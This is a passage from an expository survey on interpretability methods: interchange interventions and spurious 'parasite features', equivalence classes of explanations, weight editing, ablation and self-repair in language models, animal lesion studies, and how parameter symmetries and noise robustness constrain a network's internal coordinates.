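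Let n be the coordinate that controls the verb, which is plural when n is positive, and let g be the idle gender neuron. All the test sentences have singular subjects, so n is −1 throughout, while g is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman". The direction halfway between the two axes is (1, 1)/√2 in activation space, and the projection onto it is −3/√2 for "man" and 1/√2 for "woman". Replacing the projection in a "man" sentence with the one from a "woman" sentence adds 2 to both coordinates. This changes n from −1 to +1, so the verb becomes plural.

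Gender has no effect on the verb in ordinary runs, but the swap still got the predicted result using a value from a real run. It read the difference from g and wrote it into n. If g were only −1 or +1, the best rotation would move n exactly to 0, which isn't enough for the swap to succeed, but a general linear map could succeed by scaling up the difference first. More flexible maps therefore make such "parasite features" easier to find, although the researchers prove that rotations can find them too under stricter conditions.

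They then found parasite features in real models. In Pythia-1B, they used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates to make the subject's gender control the verb in held-out sentences. Rotations alone had a weaker effect.

The carry in addition is a more worrying case than the rule about gender, which nobody would seriously propose. A model could plausibly compute a carry, and earlier researchers had looked for one in Llama-3.1-8B with rotations and failed to find it. The slightly more flexible map did appear to find it. 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 doesn't, so if the coordinate stores the carry, moving its value from the second problem into the first should change the first answer from 91 to 81. Swaps like this worked well on new problems.

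Sutter, Yao and colleagues give several reasons to think that the model doesn't use this coordinate to carry. Removing the two-dimensional space in which they found it reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is weak evidence by itself, since the model may have another mechanism as a backup. But they also used the direction that separates carry from no-carry problems to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense for a carry.

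They also moved the activity to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the output at each. One diagonal separated problems with a carry from those without, while the answer changed along the other. For subject-verb agreement, where the link is genuine, the two directions were not perpendicular, and the activity for singular and plural subjects lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. This check can expose a false variable that has passed the interchange test, but it does not rule out that the model stores a carry in some other, perhaps non-linear, way.

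### Requiring success on new inputs

A lookup table should fail on inputs it has never seen, and Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in their language-model task. Interchange accuracy was low when the test sentences used none of the names the map was trained on. Their earlier tests were too easy because they used new sentences with familiar names.

Geiger, Harding and Icard, who helped develop causal abstraction, the theory behind these tests, make generalisation central to their answer. They accept the theorem and don't try to avoid it by ruling out complicated maps. If some map makes an algorithm's predictions about interventions correct, they grant that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour.

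They illustrate the difference with the task of comparing two pairs of objects. The natural algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are equal, then whether the two results agree. Another system might check the first pair, then compute the final answer directly from all four objects without ever checking the second pair. We could still define a variable for the second pair, since its objects are equal exactly when the first result and the final answer agree. With this definition, the system passes as an implementation of the natural algorithm, but intervening on one of the algorithm's variables may require us to rewrite several of the system's functions at once.

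Geiger, Harding and Icard think an algorithm explains more when it helps us predict what the system will do next. Suppose a child has solved the task with shapes and faces. If she really compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also manage with arrows pointing up and down. An artificial variable we constructed for the original objects gives us no reason to expect this. Geiger, Harding and Icard also want explanations to help us predict how a system will behave after further training.

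This demand answers the lookup table well but the other cases less well. The parasite features did succeed on new sentences and new sums, because the idle direction separates new inputs as well as it separates old ones. The demand doesn't help with the XOR network either, because XOR has only four inputs and the competing explanations already agree on all of them. We would need new interventions or a different task to separate these explanations.

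### Claiming only an equivalence class

We could also report all the explanations that fit the evidence instead of choosing one. Joshi and colleagues recommend this. They call a quantity identifiable up to an equivalence class if it is the same for every member of the class but differs between classes. They compare the situation to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. We can't tell the filings apart by looking at them or weighing them, but we can with a magnet.

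*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) works through a small example. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. We want to know whether the circuit is A, B or both. To test whether it is A alone, we hold B at 0, so nothing we do to B has any effect. The table gives the outputs when X is 1.

| Proposed circuit | No intervention | A set to 0 | B set to 0 |
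|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (The full network) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Without interventions, all three circuits match the network. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't single one out, because A alone and B alone are equally small. At this stage, we should report only that either pathway is enough to match the network. Setting each node to 0 then rules out both of the smaller circuits. A new test can only shrink the set of surviving explanations or leave it unchanged.

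Reporting the class is always honest but not always informative. In the XOR network, the class contains over 45,000 interpretations, so we learn little from it about how the network works unless those interpretations have something in common. In the model y = (a + b)x, by contrast, every member of the class has the same sum a + b, which may be all we wanted to know.

The purpose determines how small the class must be. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a classifier needs only a description that keeps two groups separable by a flat boundary. To steer a model, we may only need to know which group of directions carries a concept, without knowing what each direction does. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual coordinates.

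### The case for settling for control

Pragmatists go further and question whether we need to narrow the class at all. Méloux and colleagues set out the argument without fully endorsing it. If an explanation lets us predict and change what a network will do, the existence of other explanations may not matter. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient.

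In 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues proposed this attitude as a strategy for interpretability research. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose proxy tasks where success would bring progress towards an ultimate goal, then judge their methods by results on those tasks. The strategy is partly a response to a real failure, because researchers had spent a lot of effort improving internal scores, such as how sparsely a method describes a model's activity, that are weak evidence of whether the method has found the model's actual structure.

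Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal. Two internal explanations might both predict success on the proxy but differ in what they predict elsewhere. Joshi and colleagues cite probes that failed on new kinds of data and edits that stopped working when someone rephrased the question. They argue that if we identified the mechanism, we would know in advance which assumptions to check.

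The pragmatist can reply that these failures call for better tests, with rephrased questions and unfamiliar data, and that such tests don't require identifying a unique mechanism. A developer who only needs a filter for familiar requests can reasonably accept this reply. It is less convincing when the important cases are rare or have not happened yet, because nobody can test them directly and predictions about them have to rest on some account of what the model is doing.

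Control by itself also cannot support a claim about mechanism. By the theorem of Sutter and colleagues, every algorithm has some map that gives perfect control in terms of it. Pragmatists can accept this, since they no longer claim that their explanation is the only correct one. But anyone who infers from our control of the behaviour through a coordinate that the network computes the behaviour with it still has to rule out rival mechanisms.

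### What a successful edit shows

Editing a model's weights is the most direct form of control. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an edit also reveals where a language model stores the fact that was changed. The paper used causal tracing, which scrambles the model's activity for the subject of a sentence, then restores the original activity in one place at a time. Researchers had treated the places where this best recovers the right answer as where the model stores the fact, and had edited the weights there.

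Hase and colleagues found that tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer was best to edit. Edits could work well in layers that tracing had not picked out. This is good news for a pragmatist, because we can change a fact without first finding where it is stored. It also means that a successful edit is poor evidence that the original fact was stored at the edited site.

If we change g from 1 to −1 in the sign network from the first section, the network gives the opposite answer on every test input. The edit is small and completely reliable, but g carries no information about the input. We could get the same result by changing a1 and a2 from 1 to −1. To control the output, an edit only has to change something between the input and the output, and there are usually many places to do that.

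The same caution applies to edits that improve a general ability. Suppose that changing one in 5,000 of a small language model's weights raised its score on a set of competition mathematics problems from 10% to 50%. This would show that the change was enough to raise the score, given everything else in the model. The unchanged weights would probably already have supported much of what the problems require, since so few new values could hardly supply all of it.

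The rise in score would not show that the model had been using the edited weights to do mathematics. Those weights might have suppressed an ability that the rest of the model already had, for example by making it stop too early or present its answers badly. The new values might also have added information that the model lacked. In a model with a billion weights, one in 5,000 is still 200,000 numbers, enough to hold a fair amount of new information. The edit also would not show that these weights were special unless editing other sets of the same size failed to produce a similar gain.

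An edit provides more evidence about the original mechanism when a hypothesis predicts its side effects as well as its main effect. The emoticon edit in the 67-million-parameter model provided such evidence, because it mostly changed text where the chosen projection should have been active. For the imagined mathematics edit, a comparable prediction would specify which problems the model should now solve, which it should still get wrong, and which other abilities should stay the same.

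## First disagreement: does unharmed behaviour mean an unused part?

Most single deletions in a large network do little harm. If sensitivity to weight changes reveals the mechanism, it is natural to read each harmless deletion as the removal of something the mechanism does not include. That inference skips over other reasons why behaviour might survive:

- **Unused:** nothing in the computation depends on the part.
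- **Duplicated:** another part does the same job all along, and either one is enough.
- **Repaired:** other parts behave differently once this one is gone, and make up for the loss.
- **Not called on:** the part matters, but only for inputs outside the test set.

In the sign network, h2 was duplicated and z was not used on the inputs tested. Deleting a single part gives the same result in all four cases, so we need another experiment to tell them apart. We could delete the part together with others, delete it while holding the other parts at their values from the undamaged run so that they can't change in response, or delete it and try new inputs.

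| Why behaviour survived | Delete other parts too | Hold the others at their undamaged values | Try new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused | no added harm | no harm | no harm |
| Duplicated | harm once the duplicate is gone | no harm | no harm, if the duplicate covers them |
| Repaired | harm once the repairing part is gone | harm | harm where the repair fails |
| Not called on | no added harm | no harm | harm on inputs that need the part |

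"Added harm" means harm beyond what deleting the other parts alone causes. Holding the others fixed separates duplication from repair because a duplicate already does the job at its ordinary value, while a repairing part must change its value to help. Real systems can combine these cases. A part counts as unused only if every experiment comes out harmless, and nobody can try every combination of parts on every input. Neuroscientists have run some of the more informative experiments on animals.

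### A memory held on both sides of the brain

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, studied mice that had to remember briefly whether to lick left or right. During the delay, 634 of the 890 neurons recorded in a premotor area at the front of the brain fired differently depending on the coming lick. Both hemispheres have this area.

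The researchers used laser light to silence the area on one side for part of the delay. Its activity vanished, but after the light went off, it returned to where it would have been without the interruption. The silencing had little effect on the mice's choices as long as it ended at least 0.3 seconds before the signal to lick.

According to Janelia Research Campus' *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016), an account from the institute where the team worked, existing models predicted that the activity would resume where it had stopped and so run late. Because it caught up instead, the information it needed to reach the right level probably came from somewhere else. The researchers therefore silenced both sides at once. This time the activity did not recover properly, and the mice performed poorly. When the researchers cut the connection between the two sides before silencing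 one of them, the silenced side failed to recover even though the other was undisturbed.

Silencing only one side at a time would have made each side look dispensable. Silencing both sides together ruled that out and showed that the memory was duplicated. Cutting the connection between the sides showed that one copy can repair the other only if the two can communicate.

A later experiment shows how much this can vary between animals. Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, recorded from both sides at once while silencing one. Averaged over 79 sessions with 27 mice, the share of correct choices fell only from 83.9% to 77.3%. In some mice, each side kept its memory while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left side also erased the memory on the right, and that memory did not come back afterwards.

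Yet in undisturbed trials, the researchers could read the coming choice from either side. Duplicate information therefore did not guarantee that one copy would survive the loss of the other. The undisturbed side's ability to keep its own signal going during the silencing predicted recovery.

The direction of the dependence also varied with the animals' training. These mice had used their right whiskers, which send signals mainly to the left hemisphere, to feel the object that indicated where to lick. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the object on the left, the right hemisphere tended to drive the left instead. For artificial networks, this suggests that a successful probe in two places is not evidence that the network can do without either.

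### Sudden and lasting damage

The mouse experiments used brief silencing. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) found in zebra finches and rats that permanent damage to the same kind of area can give a different result (*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*).

A male zebra finch sings a learned courtship song. A brain region called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing, and it receives excitatory input from a smaller region called Nif. Researchers injected a silencing drug into Nif on both sides in five birds. The birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs had degraded into something like a young bird's babbling. Injecting the same dose just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no such effect, so the change in song was probably not caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

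The researchers permanently destroyed Nif in five other birds. The birds did not sing on the first day, but when they started again two days after surgery, their songs were much as before.

To see what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC on the same side. In the four of 11 birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, HVC's background activity dropped sharply and then recovered over several hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded, but by the second day the birds sang normally, and by the third HVC's activity during song had returned to its old pattern.

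The likely explanation is that HVC can produce the song without instructions from Nif but is adjusted to a certain amount of excitation from it. If that excitation suddenly stops, many HVC neurons no longer reach their firing threshold, and the sequence breaks off. The neurons then adjust over hours and days. The researchers simulated HVC as a chain of neurons, each setting off the next, and found that letting each neuron regulate its own activity was enough to restore the sequence. They do not rule out other mechanisms.

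Sudden damage can therefore overstate a part's role because it disturbs healthy parts downstream. In neuroscientists' terms, Nif is permissive for adult song, and only the sudden silencing makes it look instructive. The same thing happened in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Drugging the motor cortex ruined their timing, but when the researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, it performed as well as ever ten days after the operation.

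These regions still have a function. Young finches need Nif to learn a song by imitation, and rats need motor cortex to learn the lever skill. An adult bird repeating its song is not using Nif to learn, so a test of adult singing cannot reveal that role, even if the lesion is permanent.

Lasting damage has the opposite weakness, because it gives other parts time to take over. *Methods matter*, a primer on such experiments, describes two brain areas that can both trigger rapid eye movements. An animal that permanently loses one of them has only temporary difficulties, while an animal that loses both has lasting ones. The double lesion suggests that either area can trigger the movements. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the temporary deficit, which looks just like the finches', that the lost area contributed nothing to them.

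Behaviour can recover even when the original neural activity has only partly returned. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* reports on finches whose inhibitory neurons in HVC were permanently muted by an injection. Ten days later, their songs were unrecognisable. The songs eventually recovered, although activity in HVC had only partly returned to normal. The initial disruption shows that the muted neurons mattered to the intact song, but a test done only after the recovery would have missed their role.

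Artificial networks are simpler in one respect, because their weights stay fixed during a test. They can't recover overnight, and every ablation is sudden. An ablation may therefore do harm partly by giving later layers unusual input, much as happened with HVC. Retraining a damaged network is closer to a permanent lesion, since the remaining weights can adjust to take over the lost function. But even without retraining, artificial networks can partly compensate for damage within a single run.

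### Self-repair in language models

Researchers first noticed this compensation in language models while studying narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it on general text. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, before turning the scores into probabilities. Each attention head adds something to the correct token's logit directly, and also influences it indirectly through later parts. If nothing later reacted to the loss of a head, the logit would change by exactly the change in the head's direct effect. The difference is the self-repair:

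self-repair = Δlogit − Δ(direct effect).

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, using a million tokens for many of the models they tested. Self-repair was common in later layers but usually incomplete. Even for a single head, it could range from almost none on one token to more than the head's whole direct effect on another, so that the model did better without the head. They concluded that no rule such as "later heads are 70% repaired" would hold.

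Part of the effect occurs without other components changing what they do. Before computing the logits, the model divides its activity by a measure of the activity's overall size. Removing a head usually makes this measure smaller, so the division leaves the remaining activity larger. If the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and removing the head increases the scaling by 2%, the logit becomes 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5. A rough estimate, which Rushing and Nanda treat as indicative only, is that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect.

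They also found neurons that normally cancel part of an earlier head's effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Ablating the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, and the method records the difference of 0.7 as self-repair. Calling this neuron a backup would be misleading, because it was reducing the head's effect before the ablation and merely stopped afterwards.

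*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) makes this the general explanation. An ablation gives only one measurement, which cannot distinguish a part that switches on after damage from one that always responds in proportion to its input. The study therefore gave four language models pairs of true and false statements, found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the effect on the verdict, and moved those neurons' values in steps from one statement's value to the other's. A part that switches on should respond only once the signal is weak enough, whereas one that always responds in proportion should give a straight line.

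The study tested 81 later neurons and directions. For 68 of them, the contribution to the verdict depended on the signal, and a straight line predicted it well at intermediate steps left out of the fit. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. These proportions don't describe the models as a whole, because the study chose candidates whose weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. As the study acknowledges, the intermediate steps show only that the response is smooth, so another smooth curve might fit as well. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked here, far less than the earlier estimate, which was for a different task and measure.

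*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) attributes compensation to backups. Its main example is GPT-2 small completing a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. Three heads help copy the right name, "Mary", to the output. Removing all three lowers the logit margin between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of eight later heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

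These accounts disagree less than the words "backup" and "counterweight" suggest. The eight heads already contributed something in the intact model, and their contribution grew as more of the three main heads were removed. A fixed response to the main heads' signal would explain this at least as well as a switch. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* tested the same circuit and found that seven of the ten heads its intervention could reach followed the straight line. It is still unclear how far this extends to other tasks.

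On both accounts, the small drop from 2.57 to 2.29 understates what the three main heads were doing. The accounts differ over whether the intact network has spare capacity or continually opposes its own signal.

### Holding the backup fixed

Philosophers call the general problem overdetermination. The simplest test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. The bottle would have broken without her throw, because Billy's rock would have hit it a moment later. The test therefore gives the plainly wrong result that her throw didn't cause the break.

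Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern repaired the test by asking whether the outcome depends on the event when certain other facts are held fixed. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break, so her throw counts as a cause. Billy's throw doesn't count as a cause by the same test, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle with or without it.

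Their test has several versions, which differ in what values we may hold other things at. For example, two people each drop a lit match in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. If we hold one match at its actual state, lit, the forest burns whatever we do with the other. The original definition allowed us to suppose, under certain conditions, that one match was unlit. The fire then depends on the other match, so the definition counted each match as a cause. Halpern's 2015 revision allows only actual values, so neither match is a cause by itself, but the two together are, and each is part of that cause.

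The two stories correspond to repair and duplication. Billy's rock, like a repairing part, acts only if the first cause is missing, so holding it at its actual value reveals the first cause's effect. A lit match, like a duplicated part, is already enough to produce the whole effect, so removing the other match changes nothing unless we put this one out too. In a network, that means deleting both parts.

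*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports an experiment like the Suzy-and-Billy case. After removing the three main heads from GPT-2 small, it froze the eight backup heads at their outputs in the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, bringing the total loss to about 0.85, three times the loss from removing the main heads alone. This total is a better measure of how much the intact model relied on the main heads.

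Halpern and Pearl's test requires us to already have a candidate to hold fixed. Finding one can take a lot of computation. A network with 20 parts needs only 20 single deletions, but it has 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and over a million possible combinations in all. GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples.

The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* avoids most of this computation by starting from a set of parts that the researcher already considers important. It measures how much each remaining part matters with that set present and again with it removed, then ranks the parts by the increase. When the starting set is the three main heads in GPT-2 small, this takes two measurements for each of the other 141 heads, plus two shared ones. The method scored 0.941 at distinguishing the eight known backups from the rest, where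 guessing would score 0.5. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665.

This shortcut depends on choosing the right starting set. Removing other groups of three heads that did similar damage lowered the score to about 0.40. The method can also miss two backups that duplicate each other, because with the main heads gone, deleting either backup alone would still do no harm. Its success on the known circuit carries over only weakly to other cases. Its ranking correlated positively with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 further cases, but the average correlation was 0.12.

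### What a harmless deletion still tells us

Supporters of the sensitivity view can reasonably reply that, to first order, the effects of very small weight changes add up. If two directions in weight space each leave the output unchanged, so does any small step that combines them, which means a second part cannot be masking the effect of the first. Duplication and repair cause trouble when we remove whole parts, because the effects of large changes need not add.

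For deletions, the supporters' best option is to test combinations, as Bushnaq and colleagues and Dräger already do. But combined deletions cannot distinguish an unused part from one used only on inputs outside the test. Dräger's T_CC did not look like a backup in the copy task, but it could still be unused or used only on untested inputs.

A harmless deletion by itself establishes only an upper bound on a part's effect. If deleting the part changes the output by at most ε on the tested inputs, then its individual effect on those inputs, compared with the value that replaced it, is at most ε. This can be all an engineer needs to know before removing one part from a network that will only receive similar inputs. It doesn't justify also removing a second part that was harmless to delete alone, since each part may have compensated when the other was missing.

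## Second disagreement: do function and robustness fix the internal coordinates?

Some weight changes leave a network's output exactly the same on every possible input, so they are harmless in a stronger sense than any deletion. In linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse completely, a full list of these changes and a measure of the harm done by all the others only partly determine which internal coordinates the network uses. A supporter of the sensitivity view might hope that they would do so fully.

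### The same function on different axes

A two-layer linear network computes the hidden activity h = W1·x and the output y = W2·h. Take any invertible matrix A, replace W1 with A·W1, and replace W2 with W2·A⁻¹. The hidden activity changes from h to A·h, but

(W2·A⁻¹)·(A·W1)·x = W2·W1·x,

so the output is the same for every x.

Suppose that h1 = x1, h2 = x2 and y = h1 + 2h2. Let A replace the first neuron's value with h1 + h2 and leave the second unchanged. The matching readout adds the two new values, which gives (x1 + x2) + x2, the same output as before. The first neuron carries x1 in one network and x1 + x2 in the other, but no test of inputs and outputs can distinguish the two networks. The function alone therefore does not fix any internal coordinate. Small changes of this kind move the weights along some of the flat directions that a curvature analysis finds.

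Any actual network has particular weights, so we can look inside it and distinguish the original network from the altered one. For example, if the receiver's input is (0, 0) and the donor's is (1, 1), swapping the first neuron's value gives an output of 1 in the original network and 2 in the altered one. But this evidence comes from setting a neuron's value, and the fact that A preserves the function adds nothing to it.

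In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked out every choice of weights with which a two-layer linear network fits its training data as well as possible. They compared the networks' hidden activity using a similarity matrix, which lists the dot product of the activity vectors for each pair of inputs. For many solutions, this matrix can take almost any form. In a task that links items to places in a hierarchy, they found optimal weights for which the items' hidden activity, plotted as points, forms the shape of an elephant.

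Conversely, networks can have the same hidden activity but compute different functions. For example, given the same h1 and h2, one readout can compute h1 + 2h2 and another h1 − h2.

This double dissociation matters when comparing networks by their activity. When Braun, Grant and Saxe let a network's weights drift randomly among equivalent solutions, a linear decoder fitted to the initial hidden activity soon failed, although the network's function had not changed. They also tried to predict one network's hidden activity from another's. How well this worked depended mainly on which kind of solution each network had, and much less on whether the two computed the same function.

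### Noise in the input and noise in the weights

Robustness might narrow the choice where function does not. If we add random noise of variance σ² to the inputs of a linear network, the expected loss rises by

(σ²/2)·‖W2·W1‖².

Robustness to input noise depends only on the product of the two weight matrices, so A cancels out again. It can favour one function over another when both fit the training data, but it can't favour one internal representation of the same function over another. Accuracy on new data has the same limitation.

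Noise in the weights behaves differently. With a suitable scaling of the noise, Braun, Grant and Saxe prove that the expected loss depends on

‖W1·X‖² + ‖W2‖²,

where X contains the training inputs. The first term is the total size of the hidden activity and the second is the size of the readout weights, and A can change both. All the solutions that make this sum as small as possible have the same similarity matrix, which the training data determine completely. In the hierarchy task, items that are close together in the hierarchy have similar hidden activity in these solutions, and the elephant is no longer possible.

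The smallest case is the earlier two-weight network, now with w1 = a and w2 = 1/a, so the output is x whatever the value of a. Add independent noise e1 and e2, each with mean zero and variance s², to the two weights. The network now multiplies x by

(a + e1)(1/a + e2) = 1 + a·e2 + e1/a + e1·e2.

Everything after the 1 is error. When we square the error and take its average, the cross terms vanish, leaving

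(a² + 1/a²)·s² + s⁴

for inputs of −1 and +1. With a = 1 the cost is 2s² + s⁴, and with a = 2 it is 4.25s² + s⁴. If s is 0.1, the costs are 0.0201 and 0.0426, so the unbalanced network suffers about twice as much from the same noise. The hidden values for the two inputs are 2 apart when a is 1 and 4 apart when a is 2. Robustness to weight noise selects the smaller distance.

This is the best theorem supporting the sensitivity view. It shows that a network's response to weight changes can contain information about its internal representation that its inputs and outputs do not. But the theorem describes linear networks that are as robust as possible, and a trained network need not be one of them. Braun, Grant and Saxe note that their results fit the view that gradient descent tends to find solutions with small norms, though they don't show that it always does. The theorem also concerns the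 average effect of small random changes to all the weights at once, whereas Dräger compares a few chosen deletions.

### Why the axes stay free

Even under these conditions, robustness to weight noise doesn't fully fix the internal coordinates. In the one-neuron network, a = −1 is exactly as robust as a = 1, so the sign of the hidden value remains free. With more neurons, the hidden values can also undergo any rotation R, because replacing W1 with R·W1 and W2 with W2·Rᵀ changes neither the function nor the two norms that determine robustness.

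A small example shows what this means for deletions. A network carries a single signal x through two hidden neurons with incoming weights cos θ and sin θ. Their readout weights are also cos θ and sin θ, respectively, so the output is (cos²θ + sin²θ)·x = x for any angle θ.

| θ | Hidden activity when x = 1 | Cost of weight noise | Output after deleting neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 2s² + 2s⁴ | 0 |
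| 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | 2s² + 2s⁴ | 0.5x |
| 90° | (0, 1) | 2s² + 2s⁴ | x |

In all three networks, the hidden activities for x = 1 and x = −1 are a distance of 2 apart. The networks compute the same function and are equally robust to weight noise, but deleting neuron 1 destroys the output in the first, halves it in the second and has no effect in the third. Robustness can therefore fix the distances between representations without fixing their orientation relative to the neuron axes, and which deletions are harmful depends on that orientation.

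The cost is independent of θ because the noise has the same variance in every weight. Suppose instead that the noise has variance 2s² in neuron 1's weights and s² in neuron 2's. The part of the cost that depends on θ is then (4cos²θ + 2sin²θ)·s², which is 4s² at 0° and 2s² at 90°, so the most robust network puts the whole signal on neuron 2. Robustness now selects an axis, but only because the noise variance differs between the neurons. To argue that weight noise fixes the axes of a real network, we would need a reason to think the noise is uneven in this way, such as a physical difference between neurons.

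### What changes in nonlinear networks

Most networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, and a rotation before this step usually cannot be undone after it. For example, suppose two neurons compute ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x2), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. The input (1, −1) produces the activity (1, 0). If we rotate the incoming weights by 45°, the neurons receive 0 and −1.41 instead, so both output 0 and no new readout can recover the lost value.

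Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, studied the changes that do preserve the function of a network with one nonlinear hidden layer. They examined a broad class of symmetries and found that each one affects the hidden activity only by combining three operations, or by undoing them:

- Addition: new neurons join the layer but have no net effect on the output, either because their readout weights are zero or because they cancel one another.
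- Duplication: a neuron gets copies, and all the copies share its readout weight.
- Scaling: a ReLU neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by a positive number and its readout weights divided by the same number. For a function like tanh, a change of sign is possible instead.

Preserving the function exactly restricts the neuron axes much more in tanh and ReLU networks than in linear networks, because rotation is not among the transformations that preserve it. In tanh networks, every feature that the smallest equivalent network computes also appears on some neuron of every larger equivalent network, possibly with its sign flipped. ReLU networks have slightly more freedom, because a neuron can sometimes be replaced by its mirror image, which is active on the opposite side of the same boundary.

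However, it restricts distances very little. An added neuron can leave the output unchanged and dominate the similarity matrix if its activity is large. Theiss and colleagues prove that a wide enough ReLU network can be given almost any similarity pattern without changing its function, provided the number of test inputs is at most one more than the number of input dimensions and the inputs are not specially arranged. With ten test inputs, 44 extra neurons can bring the correlation with any chosen reference pattern as close to +1 or −1 as we like.

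In these nonlinear networks, the exact function ties features to neurons but does not determine the distances. This is nearly the reverse of the linear case, where weight noise determines the distances but not the axes.

Preferring small weights can also restore the distances. Theiss and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the equivalent ReLU networks of a given width with the smallest sum of squared weights have no idle features. These networks also share one similarity matrix, in which each feature counts in proportion to its contribution to the output. The theorem concerns the size of the weights rather than noise.

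The evidence on weight noise in nonlinear networks comes from simulations. Braun, Grant and Saxe trained eight ReLU networks to recognise handwritten digits, then altered them in ways that exactly preserved their function. Under weight noise, the networks with rescaled, idle or duplicated neurons lost accuracy faster than the originals, although the duplicates partly averaged out the noise. These three changes did no harm under input noise. This agrees with the linear theorem, but it shows only that the originals were more robust than the altered versions, not that they were the most robust networks possible.

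The restriction on axes has two limits. First, Theiss and colleagues don't claim to have found every way for two networks to compute the same function. Second, their symmetries preserve the output on all possible inputs, but an experiment checks only some of them. When they trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR, they obtained six different solutions in two families. All six gave the right answers on XOR's four inputs, but the two families computed different functions elsewhere, and their similarity matrices were almost uncorrelated.

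### Rescaling a recurrent network

Recurrent networks have a version of the scaling symmetry, which Stock, Harvey and colleagues (2021), in *Synaptic balancing*, describe for ReLU and linear neurons. If we halve every weight that feeds a neuron and double every weight that carries its activity onwards, the neuron's activity is halved but the output stays the same at every moment. For factors e^(hᵢ), the connection from neuron j to neuron i changes from Jᵢⱼ to

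Jᵢⱼ·e^(hⱼ − hᵢ).

This rescaling preserves the eigenvalues of the recurrent weight matrix but can change the one-way couplings that Dräger deleted. Suppose two neurons excite each other with strength 1. The eigenvalues are +1 and −1, the squared weights add up to 2, and the matrix is normal, so it has no one-way couplings. Rescaling one neuron changes the two connections to 2 and 0.5. The eigenvalues are the same, but the squared weights now add up to 4.25. By the formula for the total size of the couplings, ‖N‖² = 4.25 − 2 = 2.25, so the network now has a one-way coupling of strength 1.5, although its function is unchanged.

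In ReLU and linear networks, then, the size of the one-way couplings depends partly on how we scale the neurons. Dräger's networks use tanh, so this rescaling is not exact, but it is a good approximation while the activity stays small.

Robustness again narrows the choice. Stock and colleagues measure how strongly a small amount of noise in the activity, rather than in the weights, affects the network's dynamics. For linear neurons, their measure is 4 for the balanced pair and 6.25 for the unbalanced one. They prove that it is a convex function of the scaling factors hᵢ, so every local minimum is a global minimum. But the rescaling never moves a signal from one neuron to another, so robustness selects only the scale of each neuron's activity.

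Living circuits show a looser form of the same freedom. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a circuit from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small group of neurons that controls stomach movements in crustaceans. They found that circuits with very different synaptic strengths could behave almost identically. This doesn't require an exact symmetry, because the behaviour only has to be similar enough. The result supports the claim that function doesn't determine the weights, but it doesn't show that the same signals could lie on other axes.

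### Are neurons the natural coordinates?

If nonlinear functions act on neurons one at a time, individual neurons may be the coordinates that a trained network uses. For years, many interpretability researchers doubted this because neurons often seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an early image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using nearly perpendicular directions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that the concepts could instead lie along exactly perpendicular axes that do not match the neurons. The neurons would then look mixed only because they are rotated relative to those axes.

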